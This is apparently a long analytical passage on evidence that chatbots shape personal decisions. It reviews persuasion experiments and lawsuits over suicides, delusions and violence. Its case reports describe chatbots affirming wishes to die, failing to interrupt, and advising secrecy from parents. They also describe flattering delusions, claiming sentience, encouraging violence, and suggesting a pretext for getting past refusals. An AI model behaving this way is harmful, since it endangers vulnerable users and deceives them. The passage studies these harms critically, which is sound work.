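Many people ask chatbots about their health, work or relationships. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal problem, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

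Access to personal information raised the figure slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%. People did not become clearly more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% reported following even the advice that the researchers' software rated as most consequential, hardest to reverse and most time-consuming.

These figures overstate how much the chatbot changed people's behaviour. Every group talked to a chatbot, so the 16-point gap measures the difference between advice about problems and tips about hobbies, rather than the effect of getting any advice at all. Someone who was already thinking of going to bed earlier may have told the chatbot so, received the same suggestion and then truthfully reported following it. Participants also reported their own behaviour, and some may have wanted to please the researchers.

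The figures also don't show that people would follow harmful advice, because the researchers used software to block potentially harmful replies. Without this filter, fewer than 1% of participants would have seen such a reply. Akbulut and colleagues, who ran the DeepMind memory trial described earlier, cite an experiment in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with poor reasons. People seem to use some judgement about which advice to take, but a chatbot can give good-sounding reasons for bad advice.

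The advice had no lasting benefit for well-being compared with a chat about hobbies. People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group right after the conversation, by 0.09 points on the study's combined well-being score, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

Chatbots may also affect whether people take advice from others. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment in which some patients had access to a chatbot before seeing a doctor. These patients reported lower satisfaction, less smooth communication with the doctor and less intention to follow medical advice than patients without access. The evidence comes from real appointments rather than paid surveys, but the experiment measured whether patients intended to follow the advice, not whether they did.

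### Video against text

All of these conversations used text. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) compared text with video in two experiments with 7,609 Americans, who watched a video, read its transcript or received neither. The videos were 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. According to MIT News' *Is watching believing?*, people were modestly more likely to believe that events had happened when they saw them on video. The advantage of video was only a third as large for attitudes and behaviour, and the experiments measured only what people intended to do.

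The advantage looks larger in relative terms. MIT News also reports that the gap between video and text was as large as the gap between text and no message, which would mean video had about twice the effect of text, although both effects were small. David Rand, one of the researchers, pointed out that video may also attract more attention in a feed. A slightly more persuasive clip could then have far more influence than an article that few people read.

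Few studies follow people long enough to see whether video changes what they do. *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention* reports one that did, a randomised trial of an obesity prevention programme for Dutch adults. Both versions reduced calorie intake compared with a control group, but only the video version also reduced body mass index. Neither increased physical activity. However, *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos*, a systematic review, found mixed results for storytelling and cited earlier work in which video had smaller effects than text. One proposed explanation is that readers have to imagine the events, while viewers can take them in with little effort.

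People made those videos, whereas *CogenPVG* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that searches the web for evidence, plans an argument, generates clips, speech and music, and adds captions. At most stages, a second model criticises the result and proposes changes. The system's videos moved 36 human raters towards the intended view by an average of 0.60 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.13 to 0.44 for five other automated systems. The researchers did not compare the videos with text or with videos made by people. They also did not measure behaviour, so it remains untested whether AI-made video changes what people do, let alone leads them to harm.

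### From petitions to harmful acts

Researchers can't ethically run the direct experiment, so they have to use small losses instead, such as losing part of a bonus. Disclosing personal information is somewhat closer to a real harm. King's College London's *AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* describes research on chatbots with a hidden purpose. William Seymour, a lecturer in cybersecurity there, said the research showed a "huge gap" between how aware people were of privacy risks and what they shared.

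One reason to expect larger effects outside the laboratory is that people spend longer with chatbots there. The conversations in these experiments lasted about seven to 20 minutes, a fraction of the time Character.ai's users spend on the app each day. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that long exchanges allow a chatbot to influence someone in steps too small to notice and to adjust its approach after every reply. A person might refuse to cut off their family if a chatbot suggested it on the first evening, but agree to ignore one phone call from them.

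Trust could add to this. Enock and Margetts report in *Large language models in the UK* that 31% of regular users turn to chatbots for personal and emotional support, and that 38% of the people surveyed trust them for some personal advice. A user who has often found a chatbot's advice helpful has less reason to question the next piece of advice, even if it is dangerous.

Existing inclinations are probably the most important part of the case. In the petition experiments, signing increased mainly among people who already agreed with the cause. Someone who has thought about self-harm for months may likewise need no persuading, but be at risk from anything that turns the thought into an act. Helping supporters make a definite plan was among the most effective strategies, and a chatbot that helped a person in crisis to plan would be doing something similar. Whether this has happened has to be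 judged from the reported cases.

The main reason for doubt is that a supporter has almost no reason to refuse to sign a petition, whereas most people who think about a harmful act have powerful reasons not to go through with it, including fear, pain and the people who depend on them. Even worthwhile changes are hard to produce when they require effort. *Bloom* (2025) compared two versions of an exercise-coaching app, one with a language model and one without. Weekly activity, weighted by intensity, rose by 334 units in the group with the model and 346 in the group without it. These results show no sign of a benefit from the model, but individual changes varied so much that the study could have missed one.

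Most chatbots are also trained to avoid promoting harm. In the DeepMind study, conversations influenced people least in the health experiments, and the study suggests that safety training may have made the model more repetitive and less engaging there. The information cards were also unusually persuasive in those experiments, so safety training may not fully explain the result. Safety training would protect people less if a chatbot's safeguards weakened over a long conversation.

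Experiments on demanding but beneficial acts could narrow the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest testing vaccination and dieting, which would show how quickly a chatbot's influence shrinks as the cost to the person rises. The effect on a rare act would still be difficult to predict, because the same push can have very different effects on common and rare behaviour. Suppose people's inclination to do something follows a bell curve, and they act once it passes a threshold:

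share who act = share of the bell curve above (threshold − push)

If 40% of people would sign a petition anyway, a push of 0.33 standard deviations raises that to about 53%, an increase close to the one in the first petition experiment. If only 1 person in 10,000 would otherwise commit a harmful act, the same push would raise the figure to about 3.5 in 10,000, more than tripling the cases. A push a tenth as strong would raise it from 1 to about 1.1 in 10,000. Nobody has shown that a chatbot's influence carries over to harmful acts in this way.

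## Reported cases of self-harm

The evidence for premise 4, that a chatbot's influence can extend to serious harm, starts with individual cases. Since 2023, families, lawyers and reporters have described several people who died by suicide, or were in danger of it, after weeks or months of conversation with a chatbot. Most public information about these cases comes from one side of a lawsuit.

People having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in Britain and Ireland, at any hour.

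### What a chatbot may have done

Journalists often write that a chatbot "encouraged" a suicide, which can mean several things. A chatbot may have:

- urged the act, by telling or pressing the person to go through with it;
- supplied help, such as information, planning or writing that brought the act closer;
- affirmed the wish, by treating a wish to die as reasonable or attractive;
- discouraged outside help, by advising the person not to confide in others or seek treatment;
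- failed to interrupt, by carrying on much as before after clear signs of danger.

These labels describe the text a person received. They don't imply that the chatbot had intentions or that the text affected what happened.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that his friends would be better off without him. Acknowledging how painful this must feel is ordinary sympathy, but agreeing with him affirms his apparent wish to die. If the chatbot simply returns to the story they were writing together, it has failed to interrupt, even if its reply is kind. It could interrupt by dropping its role, asking directly about his safety or giving the number of a crisis line. It need not end the conversation, which could leave someone in danger alone.

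A single message can prove that a chatbot urged self-harm, but proving that it failed to intervene requires the complete chat record, because a selection of messages could leave out replies that recommended help.

### A Belgian user of Chai

The first widely reported case concerned a Belgian man in his thirties who died by suicide. His widow told the newspaper La Libre in March 2023 that he had become extremely anxious about climate change and had withdrawn from those around him. For six weeks he talked intensively to a character called Eliza on Chai, the app whose tests of engaging replies were described earlier. His wife had already been worried about his mental state, but she had not feared suicide. She found the conversations after his death and believed that he would still be alive without them.

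In the extracts she gave the newspaper, the chatbot wrote possessively about his love for it and did not try to dissuade him when he proposed sacrificing himself for the planet. By her account, it affirmed the wish. A few of its last messages could also be read as urging him to act on it. The published extracts don't show it directing him to seek help.

Chai's founders told the news site Vice that they had since added a notice offering help when users raised dangerous subjects. Vice's reporters still got harmful replies when they tested the app. One founder, Thomas Rianlan, said it would be wrong to blame the openly available language model the app used, because Chai's own work had made it more emotional, fun and engaging. His statement connects the case with premise 1, but it doesn't show that engagement training produced the messages this man received. The case rests on press reports, and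 there is no court record to check them against.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy, died in February 2024, aged 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.ai, its two founders and Google that October. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised Garcia's allegations in her *Order* (2025). At that stage, a judge must treat the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the summary does not confirm them.

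Garcia alleged that her son downloaded the app in April 2023 and became addicted within a couple of months. Over ten and a half months, he talked mainly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some exchanges were romantic or sexual. He spent more time alone in his room, left a school basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for a version with faster replies. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters.

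If this account is accurate, he gave the app increasing priority and was distressed without it. Clinicians look for both features in behavioural addictions. The account doesn't show whether he wanted to cut down or how many hours he spent on the app. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) cited press reports that users average more than two hours a day, well above the 80 minutes the company's chief executive gave, but the boy's own use may have differed from both averages.

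Such messages can be hard to interpret. In one exchange from the complaint, the boy wrote that the world was cruel but that he would keep living for the character's sake. The character promised not to hurt itself, then asked him to stay faithful and ignore other women. A defence lawyer could argue that the character gave him a reason to live, but the reply also continued the romance after he had revealed despair, which would count as failing to interrupt.

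Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that sues technology companies, went further, alleging that the chatbot actively encouraged suicidal thoughts and posed as a licensed therapist. The separate claim that it urged the boy to kill himself rests largely on the final messages, in which neither side mentioned suicide. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, writes only that the boy "arguably interpreted" the replies as encouragement.

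Conway's summary includes no mention of a referral to help, and no example of the chatbot assisting with the self-harm or discouraging outside help. The user did see a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but didn't know about the app and blamed social media.

The company said it cared deeply about users' safety, according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. It announced suicide-prevention resources on the day Garcia sued. In court, the defendants argued mainly that users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's speech and that the app was not legally a product.

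Conway let most of the claims proceed on 21 May 2025. She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She also allowed claims against Google, which had allegedly supplied technology and computing services, but dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

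Some headlines announced that the judge had denied chatbots free-speech rights. Her actual wording was that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", and she accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights. The order did not decide:

- whether the characters' output is protected speech;
- whether the app really had the alleged defects;
- whether any defect caused the boy's death;
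- whether a Florida court had power over the two founders personally.

Goldman considers it obvious that words strung together are speech. He also rejects the distinction between design and content, because explaining what is wrong with an app requires discussing what it does. An age check seems to be a counterexample, since it works the same way whatever the characters write, but he argues that the Constitution prevents the government from requiring one. He expected several of the judge's conclusions to look different once both sides had produced evidence.

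The case never reached that point. On 7 January 2026, Character.ai and Google agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Law360's case timeline, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, shows that lawyers were still arguing over fees from the pending settlement in late February. In a joint statement quoted by ABC 17 News, Character.ai and the plaintiffs' side praised the company's recent safety measures and the families' campaigning.

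Character.ai agreed to settle five lawsuits brought by families, two of them over suicides. Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* describes three suits from September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York, in which families blamed the defendant companies for harms including a suicide and a suicide attempt. States have also sued, starting with Kentucky in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

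Character.ai filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. Its new chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company faced high computing costs as well as lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing figures from 404 Media, reports that it spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August. That is about $7 million a month, more than its highest monthly revenue.

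Character.ai hopes to complete a sale by the end of 2026 and will otherwise shut its platform down, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN story republished by Egypt Independent. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against a company, so a jury is less likely to ever hear the remaining claims against Character.ai.

### Raine v. OpenAI

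Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, used ChatGPT, a general assistant rather than a companion app. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after his death. According to their complaint, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, came to confide in it, and was spending nearly four hours a day on it by March 2025. They allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, with the rate rising from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April.

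The parents alleged that ChatGPT gave their son practical and written help, presented his desire to die as understandable, and told him it was wise, for the time being, not to confide in his mother. Their lawyers described its conduct as encouragement, but the published extracts show help and affirmation more clearly than they show ChatGPT urging suicide.

The parents and OpenAI agree that ChatGPT sometimes directed the son to help. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had done so more than 100 times. The parents argue that the conversation continued despite these messages, and that their son got past refusals by giving a false reason for his requests, an idea they say came from ChatGPT. If so, ChatGPT still failed to interrupt the conversation, though less completely than if it had never mentioned help.

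OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It said that Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, had told people around him, and had broken the terms of use by getting round the product's safeguards. Earlier suicidal thoughts would make it harder to prove that ChatGPT started the crisis, but it could still have made the crisis worse.

In October 2025, the parents also alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules on self-harm to keep people engaged. They said the company had told its model in 2024 to continue conversations about self-harm instead of refusing them, and had relaxed the rules again in February 2025. Their son's use allegedly grew from a few dozen exchanges a day in January to around 300 in April. Internal documents supporting this account would be direct evidence for premise 1 in a case of serious harm. The rise in use cannot establish that premise, because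 a boy whose state was getting worse might have written more under any rules. OpenAI could also have changed the rules to protect users, since a flat refusal may drive a suicidal person away.

The San Francisco court now coordinates a group of similar claims under the name ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. In October 2026, lawyers were still filing suits that they expected to join the group.

### Two suits from autumn 2026

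One of those suits concerns Mathias Habib, who died at 15. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that ChatGPT led him, without prompting, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was not worth living. They say that he was healthy, at the top of his class and had no history of mental illness, and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death.

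According to this account, the chatbot affirmed the wish. The lawyers also accuse OpenAI of deliberately encouraging suicide and call its safeguards insufficient, which suggests that ChatGPT failed to intervene. Their announcement doesn't describe any attempt by ChatGPT to direct him to help and contains no response from OpenAI.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximise engagement, but the boy's father spoke of "a few conversations" over three months. If there were only a few, the alleged harm came from the content of the messages, not from heavy or compulsive use. Anyone with the full logs could check whether ChatGPT raised these ideas unprompted, as claimed, by seeing who first brought up death and how the conversation reached it.

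The other suit is against Google. In *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says*, Love (2026) reports that a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina allegedly exchanged thousands of messages with Google's Gemini model on a school laptop, often through AI Mode in Google Search. Her parents say she discussed anxiety, depression and ways of ending her life for months before the school told them.

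The clearest allegation is that Gemini failed to intervene. If it provided the information about methods, it also helped. The family's lawyers focus on how Google distributed Gemini, accusing the company of putting it into school laptops that it marketed as safe, without properly warning parents and administrators. Google had not commented when Love's report appeared, but that week it turned AI tools off by default for school pupils' accounts. The case began in a California state court, and the allegations remain unproven.

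Other families continue to sue. In June 2026, a mother alleged that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*.

### Long conversations that nobody else saw

The table applies the five labels to the accounts from the families and their lawyers. A dash means the account contains no clear example.

| Case | Urged the act | Supplied help | Affirmed the wish | Discouraged outside help | Failed to interrupt |
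|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian user of Chai | Unclear | – | Reported | – | Reported |
| Garcia | Alleged | – | Alleged | – | Alleged |
| Raine | Unclear | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged, despite referrals |
| Habib | Alleged | – | Alleged | – | Alleged |
| Gemini suit | – | Unclear | – | – | Alleged |

Only the label "failure to interrupt" applies to all five accounts. Only the Habib account fits the idea of a chatbot talking a contented person into suicide. In the others, the person was already anxious, depressed or withdrawn, or became so during months of use, and the chatbot allegedly went along with it, as one would expect from a sycophantic model.

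A friend who received the same messages might have told someone, but in most of the cases the people who might have helped did not know what the conversations contained. Setzer's therapist did not know about the app, the Belgian man's wife and Raine's parents read the messages only after the deaths, and the girl's parents heard from her school only after months.

All the cases involve use over weeks or months, and OpenAI has acknowledged a weakness that makes long conversations riskier. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published the day the Raines sued, it wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly recommend a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but give an unsafe answer many messages later. One likely reason is that after hundreds of intimate or fictional exchanges, the most probable next reply continues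 in the same manner.

Heavy use would produce some failures even if the safeguards never weakened:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (share of risky messages handled safely)^(number of risky messages)

Suppose a chatbot handles 99% of risky messages safely and its failures are independent. Someone who sends ten such messages has about a 10% chance of receiving at least one unsafe reply. For someone who sends 377, the number allegedly flagged in Raine's case, the chance is about 98%, with nearly four unsafe replies on average. Even if most of the unsafe replies came near the end of the record, an investigator would have to compare the early and late failure rates to show that safeguards weakened.

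### What selection by lawyers may hide

A complaint can quote 30 dangerous replies without showing whether the full record contains 300 replies or 30,000. OpenAI similarly argued in the Raine case that the family had chosen portions of the chats that needed more context. OpenAI also has reasons to present evidence selectively, and its count of more than 100 referrals to help doesn't show what ChatGPT wrote between them.

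Lawyers also choose which cases to bring, so we can't tell from the lawsuits which age group is most at risk. Four of the five people in these cases were aged 13 to 16. Experts told Fortune (2026) that young people may be especially vulnerable because they struggle to understand a chatbot's limitations. But teenagers also have parents who can sue on their behalf, and a jury may find a child's case more sympathetic than that of a 50-year-old with a long psychiatric history.

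The law also affects how lawyers present these cases. Conway allowed product claims about the design of an app but not about the ideas expressed in it, which gives later plaintiffs a reason to attribute harm to design. The Garcia, Raine and Habib suits all allege harm from products built to keep people engaged, but they are not independent observations because Tech Justice Law worked on all three. Internal company documents would be better evidence, but a settlement can keep them private.

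Some cases never become public. The dead person may have no relatives, or none who open the account. People whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend or see a doctor have no reason to sue, so lawsuits also leave out cases in which the chatbot helped. A neutral reader with complete logs could apply the five labels to every risky exchange, including those that went well. OpenAI gave the court Raine's chat transcripts under seal, so the judge and the parties can read them but outside researchers cannot.

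## Reported cases of delusion, violence and crime

Outside researchers have conversation records from some people whose chatbots supported false beliefs, because the users or their families provided them. The records show in detail how a chatbot can strengthen a delusion. In a smaller group of cases, known mostly from court documents and the press, people attacked or threatened others.

### How a delusional spiral develops

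A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a chatbot repeatedly affirms a user's false and growing beliefs. Suppose an accountant notices that the times printed on his receipts seem to form a pattern. A spiral might go through these steps:

1. Tentative belief: he asks a chatbot, half joking, whether the times could be a code.
2. Agreement: the chatbot calls the pattern striking and praises him for spotting it.
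3. Elaboration: it suggests who might be sending the code and what it might mean, and he brings more receipts.
4. Withdrawal: his wife is sceptical, so he stops telling her about it and spends his evenings with the chatbot.
5. Action: he leaves his job to work on the code, or confronts a shopkeeper he believes is sending it.

A doubtful reply at the second step, or a friend's at the fourth, might end the process. A sycophantic chatbot doesn't supply the doubt, and he may treat each new agreement as further evidence. The rules of probability show how much difference this can make:

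new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the belief is true ÷ chance of agreement if it is false)

Suppose a chatbot user starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a code exists (odds of 1 to 9), and assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. Each time the chatbot agrees, his odds double, so after five agreements he is 78% sure. But if the chatbot agrees with nearly everything, its agreement is worthless as evidence, and his estimate should still be about 10%.

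### What the chat logs show

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group. About four-fifths of the conversations were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had to correct in April 2025 because its responses were too flattering. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, used a Google model to label all the messages, and checked 560 of the labels by hand. The model's labels matched those of the human majority 78% of the time.

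More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Nine of the 19 logs contained invented scientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. One user set out to found a church and wrote at length as its prophet.

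Conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages, and for over 50% longer after the chatbot presented itself as sentient. These messages may have kept people talking, but users who are already absorbed are also more likely to bring up love and to keep talking.

The researchers checked by hand that users' messages were about suicide or violence, then looked separately at how chatbots responded to them.

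| User's message | Number | Chatbot discouraged the act | Chatbot encouraged or assisted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 69 | 56.4% | 9.9% |
| Violent thoughts | 82 | 16.7% | 33.3% |

In one exchange with a chatbot, a man wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it together with her.

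The 33.3% figure is uncertain. The same paper gives it as 17% elsewhere, which may be a slip, since that is also the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence. With 82 messages from at most 19 people, one or two long conversations could also strongly affect the result. The gap between the two rows still suggests that these chatbots handled violence much worse than suicide, perhaps because developers had focused their safety training on suicide.

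These percentages don't show how common spirals are. People took part because something had gone wrong, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion.

### Replaying the conversations with newer models

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested later models on 589 excerpts from 18 of these users' conversations. Each model read a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, then judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or assisting with violence. The table shows how often two groups of these behaviours appeared.

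| Source of the replies | Delusional content | Assistance with self-harm or violence |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | Under 1% |

Comparing later models with the first row overstates their improvement. The researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so even GPT-4o did much better when it answered the same messages again. Against the fairer baseline of those second GPT-4o replies, GPT-5.4 produced delusional content less than a third as often, while Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced it more often.

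Newer and larger models were not reliably safer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 affirmed a personal bond with the user in 27.0% of replies, about twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. When tested on whether it discouraged harm, GPT-5.4 did so in 63.2% of replies, compared with 25.0% in the original conversations.

Adding 350 earlier messages to the conversation history raised the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts from 30.0% to 41.1%. With GPT-5.4, longer histories also led to more delusional content and less discouragement of violence. These results are evidence from outside OpenAI of the weakness in long conversations that the company acknowledged after the Raine suit.

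When a test replays a conversation, the model has to continue from messages that another chatbot wrote, and a better reply cannot change what the user does next. Tests with simulated users avoid this problem because the user responds to each new reply. *DelusionEval* summarises several. Yeung and colleagues found that many models confirmed the simulated user's delusions, and Sam Paech, an independent researcher, found that every model he tested reinforced them. In a more abstract simulation by Chandra and colleagues, sycophancy produced delusional spirals even in users who followed the rules of probability perfectly. Simulated users may not behave like people who have spent months in a spiral, so the two kinds of test are best read together.

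### "AI psychosis" and earlier illness

"AI psychosis" is a press term, not a diagnosis. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include hallucinations, disorganised thought and speech, and delusions, which are beliefs a person keeps despite clear evidence against them. Many of the reported cases involve only delusions, so Moore and colleagues prefer the term "AI delusions", which names a symptom without implying a diagnosis.

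Delusions have long featured new technology. A well-known 1919 paper described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, in one case through invisible wires. Unlike those imagined machines, a chatbot exists and replies to the user.

There is little psychiatric evidence on how many people in these cases were already ill. Olsen and colleagues searched a large set of psychiatric case notes and found 38 patients whom chatbot use may have harmed. All of them were already in psychiatric care, so the study could not have found people who became ill with no earlier contact with a clinic. Pierre and colleagues described a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. She had also been sleeping very little and taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

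A chatbot could still have influenced a user who was already ill. Mild delusional experiences are fairly common in the general population, and according to some psychological models, an odd idea is more likely to become a delusion when other people stop questioning it. On that view, a companion that always agrees poses the greatest risk to people who are isolated or prone to psychosis.

### R v Chail

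One criminal court has heard detailed psychiatric evidence on this question. On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer at Windsor Castle arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, masked and carrying a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act.

Chail had joined the companion app Replika on 2 December and created a character called Sarai. The judge, Nicholas Hilliard, described their exchanges in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023):

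- On 5 December, Chail told the character he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him.
- On 11 December, he wrote that he would probably die. The character replied that it wanted to prevent this and that his purpose was to live.
- On 13 December, he asked whether he was mad or delusional, and it answered that it did not think so.
- On 17 December, he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. Press reports of the case quoted the character as calling this "very wise".
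- On 22 December, it reassured him that he could go after his target earlier than planned.
- On 24 December, it wrote that it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death.

Three psychiatrists gave evidence. Dr Brown and Dr Hafferty, who had treated Chail at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought he had been psychotic. He had heard voices since childhood and believed that the chatbot connected him with an angel. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, disagreed. He thought Chail was a lonely and angry young man who knew that his imaginary figures were not real and could control them.

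Brown and Blackwood disagreed less about the chatbot. Brown thought Chail's loneliness and suicidal state made him especially vulnerable to its apparent encouragement. Blackwood thought its supportive replies might have strengthened his intentions.

The judge, Hilliard, accepted that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day and that his belief about the chatbot was a delusion. But he found that Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill. Chail formed the plan early in 2021 and applied for jobs in the armed forces and the defence police partly to get closer to the royal family. Hilliard found that the psychosis began in September at the earliest. He concluded that Chail still bore significant responsibility and sentenced him to nine years' custody, beginning in hospital, with a further five years on licence.

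Chail's plan did not originate with the chatbot, because he had bought the crossbow more than three weeks before he joined Replika. The chatbot may have helped to keep him committed to it in the last weeks, and may also have helped to stop him. Chail told the police that he gave himself up because he remembered the character telling him that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted this explanation. The judge was deciding on a sentence, so he did not need to decide whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without the app.

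### The Soelberg killing and its lawsuit

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, aged 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Old Greenwich, Connecticut. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had a history of mental instability and had posted many of his ChatGPT conversations online. In some of them, ChatGPT assured him that he was not crazy and accepted his suspicion that his mother and a friend had tried to poison him through the air vents of his car.

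This case fits the pattern of a delusional spiral more closely than Chail's, because the victim was part of the delusion and ChatGPT affirmed the belief that made her seem dangerous.

In December 2025, Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft, its partner and investor, in a California court. The estate alleged that ChatGPT had strengthened Soelberg's delusions, presented the people around him as enemies and told him he could trust only the chatbot. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the claims. The conversations Soelberg published do not mention killing his mother, and the estate complained that OpenAI would not give it the complete record. Without that record, it is unclear whether he ever told ChatGPT what he intended or whether ChatGPT tried to calm him.

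### Remarks to a Texas teenager

In December 2024, two families sued Character.ai in federal court in Texas, one of them on behalf of an autistic 17-year-old whose parents restricted his phone use. According to the complaint, the chatbot introduced the idea of violence when he complained about the limits. It allegedly replied that it was not surprised to read of children killing their parents after years of abuse, and that it had no hope for his parents.

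The family alleged that the boy had become withdrawn and had attacked his parents when they tried to limit his use, but he did not kill anyone. Character.ai agreed to settle the case in January 2026, along with Garcia's. The boy had complained about screen time and had not proposed violence. The quoted message is alarming because it presents killing one's parents as an understandable response to bad treatment, but it does not instruct him to do it, and the exchange does not show how he took it.

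### The shootings at Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge

Two people died in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice, and Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the attack, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports on a survivor's lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT helped plan the shooting. In another suit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss that case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

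On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then six people at a secondary school, and finally herself. Survivors and victims' relatives are suing OpenAI. Their amended complaint, filed in December 2026, draws on her 29,000 messages with ChatGPT. ABC News' *Canadian school shooter explored violent fantasies with ChatGPT and got little pushback* (2026) reports the complaint's main claims.

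According to the complaint, the alleged shooter in a mass shooting in Canada began in December 2024 with stories in which she tortured and killed imagined characters, and ChatGPT later wrote scenes of mass violence with her as the attacker, sometimes after first refusing. The plaintiffs argue that these fantasies grew into real planning. They also allege that ChatGPT advised her on avoiding detection and, on the day of the attack, answered a question about school shootings. It allegedly told her that she would be "worshipped" (Claims Journal, *ChatGPT Told Alleged Canada Mass Shooter She'd Be 'Worshipped'*, 2026).

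OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had rejected her requests more than 1,800 times and had urged her to seek professional help in 500 messages. The refusals come to about 6% of the 29,000 messages, but the refusal rate for violent requests depends on how many of the messages were violent. Even a high rate would not rebut the complaint if ChatGPT often complied when she tried again. When she listed her own traits and asked how likely she was to commit murder, ChatGPT allegedly replied that clinicians would treat them as signs of extreme risk, an accurate warning that reached only the person who posed the danger.

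### British Columbia's suit

British Columbia sued OpenAI in the US District Court in San Francisco in September 2026, and the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the case would focus on the company's "failure to notify law enforcement", according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026).

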